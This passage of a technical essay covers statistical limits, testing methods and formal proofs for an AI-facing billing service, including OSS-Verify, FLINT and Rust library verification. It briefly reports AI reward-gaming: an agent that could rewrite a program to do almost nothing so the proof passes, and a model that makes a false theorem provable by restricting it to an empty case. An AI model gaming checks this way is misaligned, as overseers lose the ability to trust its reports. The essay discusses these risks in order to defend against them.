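Here δ is the accepted chance that the limit will ever be wrong, and ρ determines the number of calls at which the limit is tightest. The developer has to choose both before looking at any results. With 10 failures in 10,000 calls, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 250:

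1. n/4 + ρ = 2,750
2. 2 ln(20) + ln(2,750/250) = 5.99 + 2.40 = 8.39
3. B = √(2,750 × 8.39) ≈ 152
4. U = 0.001 + 0.0152 ≈ 0.016

We can explain why this works by imagining a gambler who bets that the number of failures will differ from the sum of the qₜ. The bets never favour the gambler, whatever callers do, so the chance that the gambler's money ever grows 20-fold is at most one in 20. The formula sets the limit so that the limit can be wrong only if the money has grown that much.

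The formula holds even if calls depend on each other and the mix changes. It still holds if an attacker chooses each request after seeing the previous reply, because a request that is certain to fail has a qₜ of 1 and its failure is then counted. The formula requires a correct verdict on every call, so a failure that the oracle misses makes the limit too low.

The limit in the example is 16 times the observed failure rate because the formula allows for outcomes as variable as coin tosses, and rare failures vary much less. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) gives a formula that estimates the variation from the data instead. With the paper's recommended setting, the limit is about 0.0044 for the same 10 failures if they are evenly spread.

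As long as no call has failed, the developer can make a stronger claim, because the zero-failure limit of about 3/n also holds for the average failure probability of the calls so far, even if callers change and the developer checks every day. If the calls' failure probabilities add up to 3 or more, the chance that none of them fails is at most e⁻³, or about 5%, whatever order they come in.

A limit that remains valid when results are checked repeatedly doesn't always remain valid when the mix of callers changes. The one in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) assumes independent results from a fixed distribution. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) allows the average to drift, but its limits are approximate and require the total variance to keep growing, which may not happen if a service almost stops failing.

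None of these limits applies to next month's calls. Suppose all 10 failures came in the last 1,000 calls, after a large shop switched models. The limit of 0.016 on the average is still valid, but the service has failed on 1% of calls since the switch. If other shops switch too, the rate could rise much further.

The developer can start a new sequence at each known change, such as a model release. Each new sequence adds another chance of error, so ten sequences with an overall δ of 0.05 should each use a δ of 0.005. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) recommends an automatic alarm on a measured score to detect unannounced changes. A more sensitive alarm detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. Xie argues that the old guarantee may have to be suspended and rebuilt once the alarm sounds. The billing developer could put such an alarm on the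 share of repeated refunds, which may rise before any call fails.

### When the service can refuse calls

Some failures are discovered only later. If an agent refunds the wrong €40 order, the service's records look normal until the shop complains. The developer could have the service score every refund for risk and refuse the riskiest. *Online conformal methods* adjust how strict such a rule is as outcomes become known.

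The best known is adaptive conformal inference. Let λ be the strictness of the rule, where a λ of 1 or more means that the service refuses everything. After each call, the service sets

new λ = old λ + γ(e − α)

where α is the target failure rate, γ is a small step size, and e is 1 if the service paid a refund that proved wrong and 0 otherwise. A wrong refund makes the rule much stricter, and any other outcome loosens it slightly. Adding up T of these steps shows that the average of e equals α plus the total change in λ divided by γT. Because λ can't rise more than one step above 1, the average can exceed the target by only about 1/(γT), whatever callers do. With γ = 0.01 and 10,000 calls, that is one percentage point.

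This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because every refusal counts as a success in e. A service that refuses 90% of refunds and gets a tenth of the rest wrong has an average e of only 1%. An attacker could also cause enough wrong refunds to make the service refuse everybody. And if complaints take weeks to arrive, the rule adapts weeks late.

Kotte tested the method on language models that could decline to answer. When the data changed gradually, the method reduced missed targets from 15 in 25 to one in 25. When the models moved to an entirely different dataset, the error rate among their answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. Those cases were very hard, because the models would have been wrong at least 40% of the time if they had answered everything. The paper also prints the update rule with the opposite sign, which would make a system less strict after an error. If the code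 does the same, the results are weak evidence about the method.

Kotte also proves that some promises are impossible. Suppose the service receives outcomes only for the refunds it pays, and callers can change in any way. The developer wants to promise, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the share of paid refunds that are wrong will never exceed α.

1. The service has to decide whether to pay a refund before it knows the outcome.
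2. An adversary makes sure that the first refund the service pays is a wrong one.
3. The share of wrong refunds is now one out of one, which exceeds any α below 1.

The promise therefore fails if the service can pay any refund, unless the chance that it ever pays one is at most δ. The paper's statement leaves out this small exception.

The same adversary would still succeed under Kotte's proposed solution, which is to learn the outcomes of refused calls as well, because knowing that the refused refunds were fine doesn't stop the first paid one from being wrong. Kotte's monitor does receive every outcome, but it avoids the problem by limiting a different average, taken over all past calls that scored well enough, including those the system declined. In experiments, it met the target in all 16 hard cases and still answered 65–97% of questions on easier data.

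The billing developer therefore can't promise a maximum share of wrong refunds against every possible caller, but the daily cap still limits the money lost to them. A good record on paid refunds is not evidence about the refused ones, so before loosening the rule, the developer could run refused calls on a test copy to look for broken properties, and ask shops to check a random sample of refused refunds for wrong orders.

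The developer can build an alarm from the paid refunds alone, using another of Kotte's results. The developer starts a score at 1, multiplies it by 1.99 after each wrong refund and by 0.99 after each correct one, and raises the alarm if the score reaches 20. If the probability of a wrong refund never exceeds 1%, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is at most 5%. Five wrong refunds among the first 45 would set it off. A long run of correct refunds pushes the score towards zero and delays the alarm, so the developer should reset the score to 1 after learning that the callers have changed.

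### Claims about attackers with limited resources

The worst-case argument assumes the attacker has unlimited knowledge. A real attacker has to find the failing request first, which takes time and money.

Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, suggests that a tester whose fuzzer has found nothing can base claims on an estimate of the chance that an attacker will find something. The estimate assumes that the attacker has neither more resources nor a better fuzzer than the tester.

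To limit an attacker's chance of causing a failure to 5%, the developer needs about 60 times as many clean tests as the attacker has tries, assuming both use the same request generator. After n clean tests, the failure probability could still be as high as 3/n, and at that rate an attacker who sends another n requests has a 95% chance of causing a failure. Against 10,000 tries, the developer needs 600,000 tests, which take a fast fuzzer little more than an hour. The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker with a better search method.

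The developer has some advantages over an attacker. They can read the source code, reset the service after every test and run many copies at once, while an attacker on the live service has to work within its rate limits. An account limited to 1,000 calls a day gives an attacker 30,000 tries a month. But rate limits don't help if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-source MCP server, spend as long as they like searching it for flaws, then exploit one on the live service with a single request.

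Such claims stop holding as attackers get better models. Suppose a new model is 100 times as likely per try to produce a failing request as the developer's generator was. An attacker with 100 tries then has about the same chance of success as one who had 10,000 tries with the old generator. The L-fold bound still applies, but L depends on a model nobody has released yet. If the new model can produce a kind of request that the developer's tools could never generate, no finite L applies.

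Red-team results become outdated in the same way, as happened when GPT-Red outperformed the human competitors in the same scenarios. A claim that a service or an agent withstood an attack should therefore include the date, the attacking model, what the attacker could see and the number of tries. The developer should repeat the search for successful attacks when a stronger model comes out. The claim also stops holding once somebody publishes a request that causes a failure, because the next attacker can reuse it without searching.

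## Guarantees that hold for every caller

Some guarantees last until the service changes, because they don't depend on who calls it or how often callers send each request. A claim about an attacker's resources, by contrast, expires when a better model comes out. The developer gets the lasting guarantees either by testing everything within a stated limit or by proving that a property holds after any call. Both methods still require assumptions about the service.

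### Trying every short sequence

The simplest method is to try every short sequence of calls. The developer first reduces the possible requests to a list of *abstract calls*, each standing for many similar requests. The list for the billing service might have 30 entries:

| Tool | Choices | Abstract calls |
|---|---|---|
| `create_charge` | Two real orders and an invented one, each with amounts of €100, €0 and −€100 | 9 |
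| `refund` | Two of the account's own charges and one of another account's, each with amounts of €60, €100, €150, €0 and −€60 | 15 |
| `list_charges` | The account's own customer, another account's, or none that exists | 3 |
| `send_receipt` | The same three charges as for `refund` | 3 |

The number of sequences with one to four calls is

30 + 30² + 30³ + 30⁴ = 837,930

These include the double refund, which takes three calls, so this method is certain to find it, whereas random testing was only likely to. If no sequence breaks a checked property, no caller can break one with up to four of these calls, made one at a time from the same starting state.

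Every shorter sequence is the beginning of a longer one, so the harness only has to run the 810,000 sequences of four calls. At half a million calls an hour, about the speed of a fast fuzzer, that takes six and a half hours. There are about 754 million sequences of up to six calls, and covering them takes about a year, or about two months if the harness can quickly restore a saved state instead of replaying the earlier calls.

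The method misses any fault that needs a longer sequence, such as the phone conference fault that took seven steps. It would also never test the daily cap of €1,000, because two charges of €100 allow only €200 of refunds. The developer can lower the cap to €150 in the test copy, so that two charges and two refunds exceed it. This works as long as the code treats both caps the same way.

### Covering combinations of argument values

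One call may have too many combinations of arguments to list. Suppose `create_charge` also had four settings with three valid values each. There are 81 combinations, but nine calls are enough to try every pair of values:

| Currency | Card | Receipt | Payment date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro | Debit | Email | Today |
| Euro | Credit | Text message | Tomorrow |
| Euro | Prepaid | None | End of month |
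| Pound | Debit | Text message | End of month |
| Pound | Credit | None | Today |
| Pound | Prepaid | Email | Tomorrow |
| Dollar | Debit | None | Tomorrow |
| Dollar | Credit | Email | End of month |
| Dollar | Prepaid | Text message | Today |

This table is a *covering array* of strength 2. An array of strength t contains every combination of values for any t of the arguments. If each argument has v values, the array needs at least vᵗ calls, but the number needed grows slowly as the developer adds arguments. For example, 100 on/off settings have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but ten calls can cover every pair of values for any two settings.

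A covering array is certain to trigger a failure only if the failure depends on at most t values and happens whenever they occur together. The table above would miss a failure that needs euros, a debit card and a text message. Covering all such triples takes at least 27 calls.

The values in the array should all be valid. If a call used expired credentials, the service would refuse it before looking at the currency or the card, and that pair would be counted as tested even though it wasn't. The developer should test invalid values separately, one at a time.

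### Testing a service with a limited number of states

Neither method covers long sequences, but *conformance testing* can cover sequences of any length if the developer assumes a limit on how many states the service has. It compares the service with a state model, as property-based testing does, but chooses the calls systematically.

Suppose a charge of €100 can be refunded only in steps of €50. The state model has four states: not yet charged, unrefunded, half refunded and fully refunded. The W-method, which dates from the 1970s, builds the tests in three steps:

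1. Reach each state through a known series of calls.
2. In each state, make every possible call once.
3. After each of these calls, find out which state the service is now in by making a few more calls. For example, two further refunds of €50 will both succeed only if the charge was unrefunded.

The harness resets the service before each test. If the service has only four states, the tests identify each one and check every step between them. A sequence of 1,000 calls consists of the same steps, so it must match the state model too.

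The service may also have states that the model lacks, for example because a cache sometimes returns an old balance. To allow for them, the harness makes extra calls between steps 2 and 3, in every possible combination. Each additional state requires one more call. With 30 abstract calls, four states in the model and two short sequences that tell them apart, the cost rises quickly:

| Most states the service may have | Tests |
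|---|---|
| 4 | About 240 |
| 5 | About 7,200 |
| 6 | About 216,000 |
| 7 | About 6.5 million |

Such a suite is complete for any service that has at most m states and always responds in the same way to the same sequence of calls. But the developer has to choose m, and testing from outside can't confirm that the choice is large enough. A service that goes wrong only on the hundredth refund has dozens of hidden states. Even a correct service needs 10,001 states to track a balance between €0 and €100 to the cent. A limit on the number of states is therefore easier to defend for a small component than for a whole service.

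### The most general client

A proof can remove the limits on both length and states. Khyzha and Lahav (2021), in *Abstraction for Crash-Resilient Objects (Extended Version)*, use a *most general client*, a program that may call any function of a library any number of times, with every possible argument and from several threads at once. A version for the billing service, making one call at a time, would look like this:

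```
repeat any number of times:
    choose any account whose credentials a caller may hold
    choose any tool and any arguments, valid or not
    call the service
    check every property
```

The proof has to show that the properties hold for every possible choice, so "choose" here doesn't mean picking at random. Because any real caller, whether a conventional client, an agent or a steered agent, makes one particular series of these choices, the proof covers it too.

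A proof by induction can cover every run of this program, even though nobody could run it to the end. For the refund limit, let A be the amount of a charge and R the total refunded so far.

1. A new charge has R = 0, so R ≤ A.
2. Suppose R ≤ A before a call. If the call requests a refund of r, the corrected service pays only if r is above zero and r ≤ A − R, so the new total, R + r, is at most A. If it refuses, R stays the same. The other tools never change A or R for an existing charge.

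The refund limit therefore holds after any number of calls in any order. The faulty service checks only that r ≤ A. With A = 100, R = 60 and r = 60, it issues the refund, and the total refunded becomes 120. Step 2 fails, so anyone who attempts the proof will discover the double refund.

The proof works only if calls are the only way callers can affect the service. Khyzha and Lahav describe an exception with memory that keeps its contents during a power cut. A library function can force the caller's own earlier writes to be saved, even though this doesn't appear in any argument or reply. The billing service has a similar problem if an employee can edit its database directly. The developer has to add such edits to the most general client or prevent them.

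### OSS-Verify

Proofs about real software have usually taken years of expert work. For example, seL4, the core of an operating system, took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify (Lim, Tu and colleagues, *Pre-QED*, 2026). Language models can now do much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

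The project, OSS-Verify, starts from *fuzz harnesses*, short programs that many libraries already have for passing a fuzzer's random bytes to their functions. Lim and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program, adding checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
2. Ordinary software joins this program to formal models of the processor and the operating system. It then generates the theorem that the program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 MB.
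3. A Claude agent writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long.
4. The proof checker Rocq accepts or rejects it, so people don't have to review the proof itself.

If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the new version. Because an agent could cheat by rewriting the program to do almost nothing, OSS-Verify penalizes patches and logs them for auditing.

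OSS-Verify covered 239 entry points, each with a separate harness, and found hundreds of bugs. Some of these bugs occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try.

### What a fuzz harness leaves out

These proofs cover every input to a harness, but a harness usually makes the same few calls each time. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The harness reads once, asking for 64 bytes. OSS-Verify's method can prove that this never crashes, yet the library has a bug that appears on the second read:

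```
open a stream of 64 bytes
read 40 bytes   -> bytes 1 to 40
read 40 bytes   -> bytes 41 to 80   (16 bytes past the end)
```

The library limits each read to the size of the whole stream instead of the amount left. The faulty `refund` tool has the same bug, because it compares each refund with the original charge instead of the remaining balance. A proof that covers only one refund per charge would miss that bug too.

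Lim and colleagues propose *verification harnesses*, which represent all legal callers of a library. A harness reads its input two bytes at a time. The first byte selects an operation and the second an argument, so different inputs produce different sequences of calls. The harness skips illegal operations, such as reading from a closed stream. Proving that the harness never crashes would therefore cover every legal sequence it can produce.

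AI agents write these harnesses. One extracts the library's rules from its code and documentation, another writes the harness, and a third translates the rules about call order into temporal logic, a formal language for such rules. A final step checks that the harness and the rules agree before the researchers review the result.

Lim and colleagues released harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries whose OSS-Verify proofs are public. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS because each has more than 2,000 functions, too many for anyone to review the harness properly. On average, the new harnesses include 89.3% of a library's functions, compared with 22.1% for the fuzz harnesses.

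Even the paper's own example doesn't quite cover "all legal callers." Its harness reads at most 63 bytes at a time, although the rules allow 64 and the original fuzz harness reads exactly 64. It also keeps only one stream open at a time, although Lim and colleagues mention several open streams as a legal use. Reviewers need to look for such omissions, because a proof about the harness won't reveal them.

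The new harnesses are also harder to prove, and Lim and colleagues released them as challenges for others. With a fuzz harness, the prover can follow one fixed series of calls from a fresh start, but with a verification harness it has to find an invariant that holds in every state a legal caller can reach, and show that every function preserves it. In the example, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the stream. Real libraries have much more complicated states, and the proof has to cover the compiled machine code. Ordinary fuzzing with the new harnesses has already revealed new bugs.

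### Why a service can't assume legal calls

A library developer has good reason to consider only legal callers. A C library shares memory with the program that calls it and often can't check whether an address it receives is valid. Many libraries therefore have a *calling policy*, and, as Khyzha and Lahav explain, their developers guarantee nothing to a caller that breaks it.

Callers can only send messages to a remote service, so the service can check each one before acting on it. It should reject illegal calls itself rather than make callers responsible for avoiding them.

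The billing developer should therefore remove the filter from the harness. The library harness skips illegal reads, but the billing harness should send illegal refunds and require a clean rejection each time. The rules about legal calls are still useful, but only for predicting the reply.

The proof still assumes a few limits on the caller, such as being unable to forge another account's credentials. The developer has to justify these assumptions separately, because the proof does not cover stolen passwords.

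Calling policies still make sense inside the service, where the developer controls both the caller and the code it calls. For example, the refund code might use a lock that it must release before taking it again. Khyzha and Lahav proved that the developer can check that the code follows this rule using only the lock's specification.

### Checking access on every endpoint

Ownership is the billing property that web services most often get wrong. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that broken access control has topped the OWASP list of web security risks since 2021. The paper presents FLINT, a tool that reads a service's code and tries to verify the access checks on each endpoint (a function that handles an outside request). FLINT assumes that an attacker with a valid login can choose every value in a request and knows other users' record numbers.

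FLINT requires a check before each access to a record, on every path through the code. The check must:

- concern the caller who is logged in
- concern the record that the code is about to use
- stop the request if it fails
- be strong enough, so that permission to read doesn't allow a change

A language model lists the records that each endpoint uses and quotes the lines that seem to protect them. Ordinary program analysis then traces where the values in those lines come from. Only this analysis can mark an access as safe, although the model can flag one as suspicious.

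This division of work matters because a useless check can look convincing. In a popular business-intelligence platform, users can delete their access tokens. The code checks whether the caller may delete a token belonging to a certain user, but it fills in the caller's own name as the owner, so the check always passes and the code deletes whichever token was specified in the request. When Yang and colleagues asked a model whether the deletion was restricted, it cited this check. FLINT rejected the check because none of its values came from the stored token.

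FLINT found 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source applications. On 69 pairs of vulnerable and fixed endpoints, it flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, while the same model alone flagged 46.7%. Yang and colleagues also gave FLINT 2,926 fabricated claims about checks, and none led it to clear an unguarded access.

Yang and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions about the code and the analysis, a false claim by the model can't clear an access the model has listed. The proof doesn't cover accesses the model overlooks. The billing service has only four tools, so its developer can list every access by hand instead of relying on the model to find them.

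### The Rust standard library

The effort to verify the standard library of the Rust programming language shows how far such proofs can extend across a large codebase. Rust's compiler prevents many memory errors, but about 7,500 of the library's roughly 34,000 functions are marked "unsafe", which lets them do things the compiler can't check. Since November 2024, Amazon Web Services and the Rust Foundation have offered rewards for proofs that this code never causes *undefined behavior*, such as reading outside an array.

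*Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, by Cook, Delmas and colleagues, reports that contributors wrote 725 harnesses by hand for one of the tools, Kani, in the first 15 months. The researchers then built Autoharness to generate them. Each harness calls one function with symbolic values that stand for all possible inputs, and Kani explores every path. If the code contains a loop, Kani normally follows it up to a set number of repetitions and reports a failure if the loop could run longer.

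Autoharness produced 16,748 harnesses, and Kani verified 11,970 of them. The rest failed because of timeouts, missing models or unsupported features. Only 989 functions, including those with handwritten harnesses, have been proved to meet a *contract*, which states what a function requires and what it must achieve.

Most of the generated harnesses don't restrict inputs to values that earlier calls could have produced. For example, Rust's Duration type stores nanoseconds in a field that should always be below one billion, but a harness may try any number that fits in the field. If the function passes anyway, the order of earlier calls doesn't matter, but if it fails, no caller may be able to create the input that caused the failure. The billing developer would face the same problem if a test started from a €100 charge with €120 already refunded, and would need an invariant to rule that state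 out.

The contest also produced a stronger proof for `LinkedList`, a data structure with many hand-managed pointers. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026), the proof directly covers 19 functions and holds for any caller that the compiler's type checks accept. The compiler therefore filters out illegal calls. A billing service has no compiler checking its callers, so it has to check each request when it arrives.

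The effort has so far found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, which the Rust Foundation credits to the library's earlier testing. It did find several documentation errors and one operation that returned an incorrect result. Autoharness still skips more than 9,600 generic functions, which work with many types of data.

### Where proofs fail

A proof can be correct and still establish the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification services, describe an example in *The proof is in the spec*. A model had to formalize the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The model restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met and the false claim can be proved.

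A billing theorem about "every refund on an account with no charges" would be just as empty. The developer can detect this with mutation testing, by removing the balance check and confirming that the proof fails. They should also prove that the service accepts a valid refund.

A language model that translates code into a formal language may also describe code other than what it was given. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude to model how the database Etcd implements the Raft protocol, it essentially returned the specification from the original Raft paper. OSS-Verify avoids this problem by generating its theorem from the compiled program.

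Concurrency can invalidate an otherwise sound proof. The proof of the refund limit depends on R staying the same between the check and the payment, but R may change when two refunds arrive at once. The developer can fix this by having the database check and reserve the refund in one indivisible step before the service pays. OSS-Verify's model covers only single-threaded programs, and the Rust contest's challenges on shared data are still unsolved.

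Every proof also relies on a *trusted base*, the parts that it assumes are correct. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the messaging protocol Signal, down to its machine code. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long, but they depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the CPU. A mistake in those lines could invalidate the result without the proof checker detecting it. A proof about the billing service would likewise depend on assumptions about the database and the card processor.

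*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested for bugs that such assumptions can hide. AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression software, and proved it correct in the language Lean. One main theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 GB returns the original. The theorem doesn't cover a malicious file that lean-zip didn't compress.

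A Claude agent fuzzed the program about 106 million times without being told that it was verified. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere:

- The part that reads ZIP archives had no proofs. A file of 156 bytes could claim to contain several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.
- Lean's own runtime, which every Lean program relies on, could write past the end of a buffer. To store n bytes, it reserved 24 + n. If n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read far more into them.

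A billing developer who has proved the refund code correct should keep fuzzing the complete service, because an attacker can also reach the web server, the request parser and the database driver with an ordinary request.
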